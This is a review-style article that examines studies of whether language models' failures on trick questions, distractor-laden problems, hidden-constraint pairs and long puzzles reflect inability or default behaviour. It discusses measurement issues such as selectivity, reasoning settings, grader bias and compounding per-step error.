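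The finding about default behaviour still holds. With this prompt, most of these models often treated a plain question as a riddle because it looked like one. The size of the effect is less certain for any single model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers' 95% interval for accuracy on the altered riddles runs from 19.5% to 43.3%. The interval is wide because the model's roughly 300 answers covered only 30 riddles.

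The study's broader conclusion, that models "do not evaluate problem content" to decide what sort of answer is needed, is too strong. The models gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, so changing a few words changed their approach about a third of the time. People shifted in the same direction but further, from 63.3% to 11.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted further still, from 97.6% to 3.4%. By the study's own measure, one of the nine models was at least as flexible as the participants. The results can't show whether the other eight would have done better with reasoning on.

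### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Akimitsu's own experiment is a purer test of default behaviour because it left every model's reasoning setting at its default. It used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in two versions, one of which includes a red herring (a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the solution). The problems are typically 226 words long, and the red herring adds about 37. Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for a full explanation, and repeated everything five times.

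Without the passage, the models got 58.7% of the answers right. Adding it lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Scores fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained a negligible 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the passage.

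The models seldom refused or contradicted themselves. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about 85% of the time, with or without the passage. With the passage, however, the share of explanations that matched the correct solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. So the passage usually misdirected the reasoning itself, and a reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the explanation would have missed the error.

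Akimitsu sorted the models into three types by what they do when nobody sets a reasoning option. The last column below shows each type's loss divided by its score without the passage.

| Type | Number of models | Without the passage | With the passage | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason but does not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
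| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The middle type includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Here "can reason" describes the product, meaning that the model accepts a setting that turns reasoning on but produced no separate stream of reasoning without it. Models of any type can still write out steps in the visible answer, and 58% of the answers contained some explanation even when the prompt hadn't asked for one. The label is useful because it identifies models that testers should score with reasoning turned on as well as at the default setting, as with GPT-5.2 on the car-wash question.

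The data suggest that any protection reasoning ability gave against the red herring was too small to detect, which is a weaker claim than Akimitsu's statement that it "confers no protection". The difference between the first two types could plausibly range from about 6 points in favour of the models that reason by default to about 3 points against them. Akimitsu acknowledges that this null result doesn't show that the types are alike.

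The answer also depends on how one measures the losses. The three losses are similar in percentage points, but the models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their right answers, while those without a reasoning mode lost nearly a third. Percentage points are the better measure of how many more wrong answers a user can expect. To judge whether reasoning helps a model keep a solution it would otherwise find, the share of right answers lost is more useful, and reasoning models lost a smaller share.

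Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the three types consist of different models, and those that reason by default are probably also newer and better trained. Testing GPT-5.4 on the same problems with reasoning off and then on would isolate the effect better. Akimitsu didn't do this, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a user changed the setting.

Akimitsu also claims that when the red herring is present, a model with no reasoning mode tends to repeat one wrong answer, while a reasoning model's answers vary more. The effect is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the red herring lowered consistency by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for those without a reasoning mode. Akimitsu set the temperature to zero to keep answers stable, but that setting has no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models or DeepSeek R1, so conditions weren't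 quite the same for all the models.

The study also contains a real case of question filtering. In the part of the data with difficulty ratings, the passage lowered scores by 12.6 points. When Akimitsu dropped the cases in which a model had never solved a problem in ten attempts without the passage, the loss grew to 17.1 points. Dropping every case that a model had solved less than half the time increased the loss to 21.4 points.

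Akimitsu looked at these subsets because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. That accounts for most of the first increase, but regression to the mean probably adds to it. If the dropped cases had shown no change, removing them would have raised the loss only to about 15.8 points. The extra 1.3 points imply that the models got roughly 5% of the dropped cases right with the red herring, after getting none right without it. An irrelevant passage is unlikely to have helped them. More likely, they had a small chance of success all along and were unlucky in the first ten attempts. Akimitsu sensibly kept the unfiltered figure as the main result.

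Answers can also be missing for technical reasons. In a pilot with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit on three of six calls because its reasoning counted towards it. Marking such answers wrong would have understated the model's ability, but leaving them out could have overstated it, since models tend to reason longest on the hardest problems. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 and retried the answers that were still cut off. Only 198 of 45,600 planned answers ended up without a score, spread evenly across the conditions.

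Akimitsu left out GPT-5.5 Pro because of its cost, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 as graders instead of testing them. These were probably among the stronger models available, so the average of 38 may understate what the best models would have scored.

The paper is a single-author preprint dated August 3, 2026, and it needs replication. Akimitsu has published the design and code but withholds the problems to keep them out of training data. Other researchers must request them to check that the added passages are irrelevant. No people took the exam, so it is unknown whether a graduate student would have lost more or less than 12 points.

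### When reasoning leads to a different standard

A comparison in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) gives a reason not to assume that a model scores at least as well with reasoning on as with it off. For each of 200 short inferences, the model had to decide whether the conclusion follows, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Textbook logic and everyday judgment disagree on some of the inferences.

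One inference starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. Conversely, most people would infer from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, but that doesn't follow in the standard logic of permission.

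The researchers compared four open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, with three models that have no reasoning mode. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where logic and everyday judgment agree, but on inferences like the one about the blue car, they agreed with everyday judgment close to 0% of the time. When prompted to think step by step, the models without a reasoning mode often came closer to everyday judgment than the reasoning models did, even in some pairs built from the same base model.

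These low scores are hard to call failures of reasoning, because they measure how a model interprets the question by default. The prompt asked whether one statement follows from another without saying which standard to use. In one transcript, a Qwen reasoning model used the logician's standard, translated the statements into symbols, and correctly worked out that the second follows from the first.

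Ozeki and colleagues then told the models which standard to use. They scored each model on the inferences where the two standards disagree, subtracting the share of answers that fit everyday judgment from the share that fit formal logic. A score of 1 means that a model always followed formal logic, and −1 that it always followed everyday judgment. Most models scored close to 1 when told to be formal, but none scored much below −0.65 when told to go by everyday intuition. Even the best gave the everyday answer only about 82% of the time, assuming it never answered "undetermined". The two gpt-oss models stayed near zero.

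Instructions explain only part of the default behaviour, and these models were much easier to push towards formal logic than away from it. The standard itself is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers took their everyday labels from the literature in logic and linguistics and haven't yet checked them against the judgments of large numbers of people.

Switching reasoning on can change a model's default score by changing how the model interprets the question, as well as how carefully it answers. A more literal reading would have helped on the altered riddles, but on an inference about cake it can produce an answer that doesn't match how a host would understand the situation.

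### Answers that appear only on request

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives an extreme example of a gap between what models produce by default and what they produce when asked. In February 2026, Shigemura had GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write stories and give practical advice about ten kinds of difficulty, such as a missed deadline or a quarrel. The study measured how often something without a cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence, solved the problem. None of the 300 texts, 150 of which were stories, contained such a solution.

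Shigemura then asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions. The models supplied them in 75 of 90 trials, with success rates between 80% and 87%. Zero cases in 300 is good evidence that the default rate was below about 1.2% with the original prompts, but it would have been a very poor estimate of what the models could write.

The 0% and 83% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the direct requests asked for examples rather than whole stories that end in a miracle. Shigemura labelled all the texts alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, which pushes the default figure towards zero. The direct requests were also added later, without a plan fixed in advance. Shigemura describes the result as suppression, but a prompt about a character facing a challenge may simply tend to produce a story in which the character deals with it. None of these problems is large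 enough to close the gap.

The study is about content, so it is only partly comparable to tests of reasoning. A tester can ask for a supernatural ending by name, because the point is only to see whether the model can produce one, but naming the answer to a reasoning problem would give it away. The tester can instead request a method, such as checking whether a riddle really contains a trick. If the model then succeeds, it failed by default at least partly because it didn't use that method unprompted.

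### Settings that published tests leave out

All of this depends on knowing how the tester ran the model, which readers of a study usually don't know. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample of its work against human coders. Of 524 full texts about models capable of reasoning, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts.

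For nearly four in five of those full texts, then, a low score could come from a model that reasoned and failed or from one that never reasoned. For the audit, the researchers could get machine-readable full texts of only about a quarter of the papers, and the rest may report their settings better or worse.

Papers also tend to test models that are no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research organization. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the researchers usually had to assume one, generally 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and used a model with a score on the index, the typical gap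 was only 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but its size depends heavily on the assumed dates or on which papers state one.

Testing an old model can be useful, since a hospital that still uses GPT-4o mini needs to know how it performs. The problem is a conclusion broader than the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general. They describe an invented but typical case in which a study tests GPT-4o mini with reasoning off and no tools, and its abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't claim that a better model would have passed.

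The riddle study could be misreported in the same way. Summarising it as "AI models can't tell a trick question from a plain one" would turn the default behaviour of nine models into a claim about what all models can do, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% already contradicts that claim. A sound summary would be "In a June 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking gave acceptable answers to 98% of 30 well-known riddles but to only 35% of versions with the trick removed, when the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation."

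## Whether a model that is sometimes right is sometimes reasoning

GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly seven times out of ten. This shows unreliable reasoning only if the seven correct answers came from reasoning. They might instead have come from a habit that happens to fit the question. For example, someone who always recommends driving will get the car-wash question right, but will also tell people to drive 50 meters for a cup of coffee.

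A model that answers by habit will get every question of the same kind right, so asking more of them won't expose the habit. A tester needs a second question that looks much the same but has the opposite answer.

### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

An early dispute of this kind began in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received. Kevin Lacker tested it in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* by starting the text with sample questions and answers. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, he found that it did well on simple factual questions but answered absurd ones just as readily. For example, it answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

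Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt has to establish what the AI in the conversation can do. When he added an instruction to answer nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples, GPT-3 began to reject nonsense questions. The ability to do so seemed to be present but not used by default.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then tried a longer version of his prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Most of its mistakes were on questions it could not have answered, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the prompt's examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this, and the count of 29 accepted questions includes the corrected answer.

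The most useful part of the test turned four of the prompt's nonsense examples into sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 accepted "What is the square root of 16?" (originally "banana"). It rejected the other three, including "Where do people learn to play piano?" (originally about rocks). Resemblance to an example often decided the answer, but not always, since GPT-3 rejected a question about a pencil's kidneys and correctly said that a cow has two kidneys.

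The dispute resumed in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions to argue in *The Economist* that it understood nothing. A post on LessWrong responded with a prompt much like Cammarata's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that this prompt made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Because people also say "be real" to questions they couldn't be expected to answer, he allowed "I don't know" as a third reply.

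GPT-3 still rejected sensible but odd questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. But it replied "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster, correctly treating only the lobster question as nonsense. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that his sample was very small.

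In the comments on the LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one reader explained why a warning makes the task so much easier. Suppose that without a warning, one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% confident that a given question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely from a nonsense question as from a sensible one. If a warning raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence only 8 times as likely is enough. An odd combination of words, such as "prime number" and "Obama", might supply that much without any understanding of the question. (The probabilities are the reader's guesses.)

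Another commenter blamed poor sampling. When set to generate 20 answers and keep the best, GPT-3 stopped dismissing unanswerable questions as nonsense. But its last five answers all began "There is no record of", so it may just have replaced one stock response with another.

### The same question with the constraint removed

*The Model Says Walk* turns the idea of a second question into a measurement. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car there, so they should walk. The study calls the car's having to be there a hidden constraint, and scores how far a model's answer changes when the constraint is removed. If a "drive-type" answer is the one the constraint requires, selectivity is

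$$S = P(\text{drive-type}\mid\text{constraint applies}) - P(\text{drive-type}\mid\text{constraint removed})$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always answers "walk" or picks between the two at random.

Treating "yo be real" as the drive-type answer gives GPT-3 a selectivity of about 0.74 on the 51 questions (14/15 minus 7/36). This figure is generous because most of the sensible questions looked nothing like the nonsense ones, and GPT-3 usually failed when they did look alike.

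The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of nearly identical scenarios. In one pair, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. They finalized the pairs before showing them to any model. In July 2026, they gave each version to each of ten models seven times, with default reasoning settings and an empty system prompt.

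GPT-5.4 gave the drive-type answer 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity is 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867, but this figure is biased upward because the raters' own agreement determined which pairs stayed in the set. The four-out-of-five rule alone guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

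| | Drive-type answer, constraint applies | Drive-type answer, constraint removed | Selectivity | Rank on first column | Rank on selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
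| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | | |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it dropped from first place to fourth because it gave the drive-type answer in 18% of cases where nothing required it. The order of the top five is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. It is clearer that all ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed ones that were present. An ordinary test, which only includes questions where the constraint is present, therefore overstates how well every model does. GPT-5.4 scores 91.6% on that test but averages 80.5% across the versions with and without the constraint.

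Judged by its most frequent answer to each version, GPT-5.4 was right on both versions in 63 pairs, gave the drive-type answer to both in 29, and missed the constraint in the other 8. Its answers seldom changed between repeats. It consistently distinguishes the two versions in some situations and consistently fails to in others, so the 0.61 doesn't mean that it takes the constraint into account on 61% of attempts. This pattern differs from GPT-5's inconsistent answers on the car wash, and "unreliable" is a poor word for it.

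All of GPT-5.4's misses were on 16 pairs of the car-wash kind, in which something has to be present at the destination. It chose the drive-type answer on 47% of those and on 100% of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 16 right when the constraint applied. When asked about walking across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Paired questions also offer some protection against memorized answers. A model that has learned from the internet that the answer is "drive" will give the same answer to the gift card question, where it is wrong.

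The grader can also make the test inaccurate. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of answers after being told which constraint each scenario was about. When that constraint had been removed from the scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With a neutral description of the task, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

### The answer at every distance

For seven models that anyone can download, the researchers subtracted the log probability of "drive" from that of "walk", so a positive score means the model gave "walk" the higher probability. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for two errands, getting a car washed and buying coffee.

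For coffee, a sensible score starts high and falls with distance. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because walking is useless however close the place is. If the constraint governed the decision, the car-wash curve would be flat. Instead, in all seven models it had roughly the same falling shape as the coffee curve, only lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

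Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a negative shift. The constraint made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but the choice otherwise still depended on the distance.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Car-wash answer becomes "drive" at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
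| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favored driving at the test question's distance of 100 meters, and it did so in all six wordings the researchers tried. On an ordinary test, it would look like the only model that understood the question.

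But its shift of −2.5 is hardly larger than the −2.0 of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which got every wording wrong. It differs in having a weak preference for walking in general. Even for coffee 10 meters away, it gives walking only about 71% and driving 29%, so a modest shift is enough to put "drive" ahead. Its car-wash curve falls with distance like the others.

A broader test supports this explanation. The same researchers asked 14 models 142 questions with various hidden constraints and let them answer freely. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest, and it was right only 32% of the time on questions like the car-wash one. It may have reasoned about some of these, but its success on the famous question is no evidence that it did.

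The curves show probabilities measured immediately after the question, before a model could write anything. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before answering, so their curves show an initial leaning, which may differ from the answer a user would get.

### Prompts that fix the car wash

If a prompt takes a model from always wrong to always right, the prompt seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. Jo reports the largest improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 of 20 correct with the bare question to 20 of 20 with a prompt that combined everything he tried, including an expert role, a template (situation, task, action, result), facts about the user's car, and a statement that it needed a wash after a road trip.

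The template accounted for most of the improvement. The expert role alone scored 0, the template without the facts about the car scored 17 out of 20, and adding those facts raised the score to 19. In all 17 successes without the facts, the model had described the task as something to do with the car, while in the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there. The answer therefore followed from the goal the model had just written down, which is some evidence that the template led to reasoning.

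But the improvement was fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same template to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the template inside the 60-line prompt of a job interview coaching product, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which he thinks made the model answer before it had reasoned. In one test the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", went through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. His explanation is plausible but untested, because he never removed those instructions one at a time. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words.

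Neither study included a version of the question without the constraint. A prompt full of details about a parked car could lead a model to answer "drive" for any errand, and the model would still score 20 out of 20.

*The Model Says Walk* does include that check, with three prompts tested on four models, for twelve comparisons. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Selectivity improved by more than chance could explain in only one comparison, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, from an already high 0.84. The estimated change was negative in six of the twelve.

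Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its accuracy hardly changed when the constraint applied, but it gave the drive-type answer 5 points more often when the constraint was absent. When prompted to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 did as well as before in cases where the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would have shown no harm. But its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it more often answered as if a constraint applied when none did.

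Most of these models rarely missed a constraint, so they may have had little room to improve, but GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the car-wash type. A prompt that fixed those misses would have raised its overall accuracy when the constraint applied by about 8 points, whereas all four prompts raised it by 0.4.

The test format is a more serious problem. Models had to put their choice, A or B, on the first line of the reply. If that rule also applied in the prompting tests, as it seems to have, a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose before it could list any conditions. Jo thinks this order ruined his template. The order would explain why the prompts hardly affected GPT-5.4, which doesn't reason by default, while one of them had a huge effect on DeepSeek R1, which reasons before its visible reply.

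The researchers' other results are also less negative than their summary. In their broader set of 500 questions, the instruction to list conditions raised the share GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten by 11 points with the constraint and 12 points without it. This looks like a real improvement, but those questions are not close pairs, and the grader had been told the constraint. For Llama 4 Scout, the same prompt raised the overall score by 7 points but lowered it by 10 points on the questions where the constraint applied.

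The twelve comparisons show that three generic prompts don't reliably improve selectivity when the answer comes first. Nobody has tried Jo's template on pairs, so we don't yet know whether it fails too. Running the gift-card question twenty times would be an easy way to start.

### Traps without harmless versions

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues claimed that such failures are a matter of "elicitation, not competence", but their claim has the same problem. They call the failure salience bias, meaning that prominent details such as prices and distances lead a model to calculate instead of considering whether the task is possible. In one of their items, a user asks how many trips it will take to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. In another, someone plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam from the day before yesterday.

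Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%. These rates are a poor measure of performance in ordinary use, because the researchers selected items that strong models had failed. Models failed more often on questions with more distracting numbers.

The main evidence for hidden competence comes from a follow-up test by Wu and colleagues. They took the cases in which a model had noticed the impossibility but carried on anyway, and asked four of the models about the impossibility without the task. At least 90% of the new replies were correct. Because the models had already noticed the impossibility in these cases, the result doesn't show that they had the relevant knowledge when they never mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four, failed without mentioning the impossibility on 41% of all items.

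An instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions make the task possible also raised scores, from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But every task in the set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The prompt also works much like the warning to GPT-3 about nonsense, because it suggests that the task may be impossible before the model has considered the details. Showing that the models had become better at recognizing impossible tasks would require including possible ones, such as carrying the sand in a bucket.

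### Whether a partial effect is weak reasoning

All ten models had a selectivity well above zero, and in all seven distance tests the car wash shifted the score towards driving. A defender can say this is already a weak form of reasoning, in which the model considers the constraint but gives it too little weight. Many practical reasons do favor one option without ruling out the other, as when a heavy bag is a reason to drive but doesn't make walking pointless.

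Wu and colleagues put a version of this idea into a formula. If $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence that a task is impossible, $\Lambda$ is the total pull of the distracting details, and $p$ is the probability of avoiding the trap, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{\mu-\Lambda}$$

With $\mu = 2$ and no distractions, the model avoids the trap 88% of the time. Six distracting numbers that each add 0.5 to $\Lambda$ reduce this to 27%, although the evidence counts for as much as before. (These values are only an illustration, and the researchers don't claim that models really work this way.)

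A model can also answer correctly every time if it gives the constraint enough weight. *The Model Says Walk* varied two other details for six of the open models: the price charged by a cheaper shop that can't do the job, and the distance to carry a heavy purchase home. The curves again rose or fell with the misleading detail, but most of the models chose correctly at every value tested.

The reply works less well for the car wash itself. Someone who would drive there from a kilometer away but walk from 200 meters has missed that distance doesn't matter if the car stays at home. Giving the car more weight would correct the answer but not that mistake.

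A shift towards driving also doesn't have to come from the constraint. The coffee question doesn't mention a car, so the word "car" alone might make "drive" more likely. Even the couch and the lamp differ in what people usually say about moving them. A harder test would use a question where the word "car" suggests driving but the car's location requires walking: "My car is ready at the car wash 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive to pick it up?" If a model answered both this and the original question correctly, in many wordings, that would be much stronger evidence that it was reasoning about where the car is. Until then, it is safer to say only that these models are sensitive to the constraint.

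All of these tests measure behaviour, and the researchers say that "right for the wrong reason" is not a claim about what a model computes. They suggest using the pairs to study what happens inside a model, since comparing two nearly identical questions makes it easier to find what changes there when the constraint is removed.

A model's written reasoning is only a partial substitute. In about a tenth of the failures in Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply added that the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

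## Whether failure on long problems is inability or accumulated error

The car-wash question takes only a step or two of reasoning. Other problems take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the final answer wrong. A model that fails one of these problems may lack a correct method for solving it, or it may apply one and make a mistake in a single step.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025 with an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. It tested models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules.

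| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
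| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with $n$ |

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They ran each puzzle size 25 times, gave most models up to 64,000 tokens and allowed no tools. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. The researchers left out replies that didn't follow the requested format.

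On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

Two other findings attracted as much attention. Reasoning models used more tokens as a puzzle grew, but began using fewer near the point of collapse, even though most were far below their token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini. The models also still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt.

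"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current methods may face fundamental barriers. An important part of its case was that models failed even when given the algorithm. Following an algorithm should take far less work than finding a solution, so a model that fails at this seems unable to carry out logical steps.

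### What the critics left standing

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments had measured their own design. (Lawsen had the idea and ran the tests, but credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

Lawsen's first objection is that some solutions are too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit. Thirteen disks need about 82,000, so a model would fail however well it reasoned. Apple's researchers later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

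He suggests that the models stopped when they could have continued. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Another critic, who repeated the Hanoi test, found that with nine or more disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Giving up is a more ordinary explanation for the falling token use than a limit on reasoning. The fall is still part of these models' default behaviour, and giving up at nine disks doesn't explain errors at seven or eight.

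The objection to River Crossing is that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it, and they dropped these cases too. But most of the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around move 4, although it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. In one attempt with just two pairs, it wrongly reported a broken rule when both actors were on one bank and both agents on the other.

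The critics' objections do least to weaken the finding that models get further in the Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any decision, which helps explain the difference but doesn't refute it. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, which would fit the sceptical view that they rely on familiar solutions.

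Lawsen's last main objection is that writing out every move tests patience more than understanding. He asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials for a firm figure. Apple's researchers replied that such programs are probably in the training data and compared using one to letting software do the integration in a maths exam. They have a point, since the program is a textbook exercise. Still, a model that can write the program has the method available, so its failure to list the moves must have some other cause.

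If a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, giving it the algorithm should make little difference. Shojaee and colleagues tried to address this by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends, so following it takes more steps than the solution itself. The Checker Jumping result therefore doesn't show that a model fails when told which move comes next.

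### How small errors add up

If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability $p$ completes $n$ moves without a mistake with probability $p^n$, as with pass^k. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
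| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve nine disks 60% of the time, ten disks 36%, eleven 13% and twelve under 2%. On a graph, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the accuracy per move stays the same.

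DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. It solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve the nine-disk puzzle, where Apple's researchers say its performance collapses, only about 3% of the time, so it could easily fail all 25 attempts.

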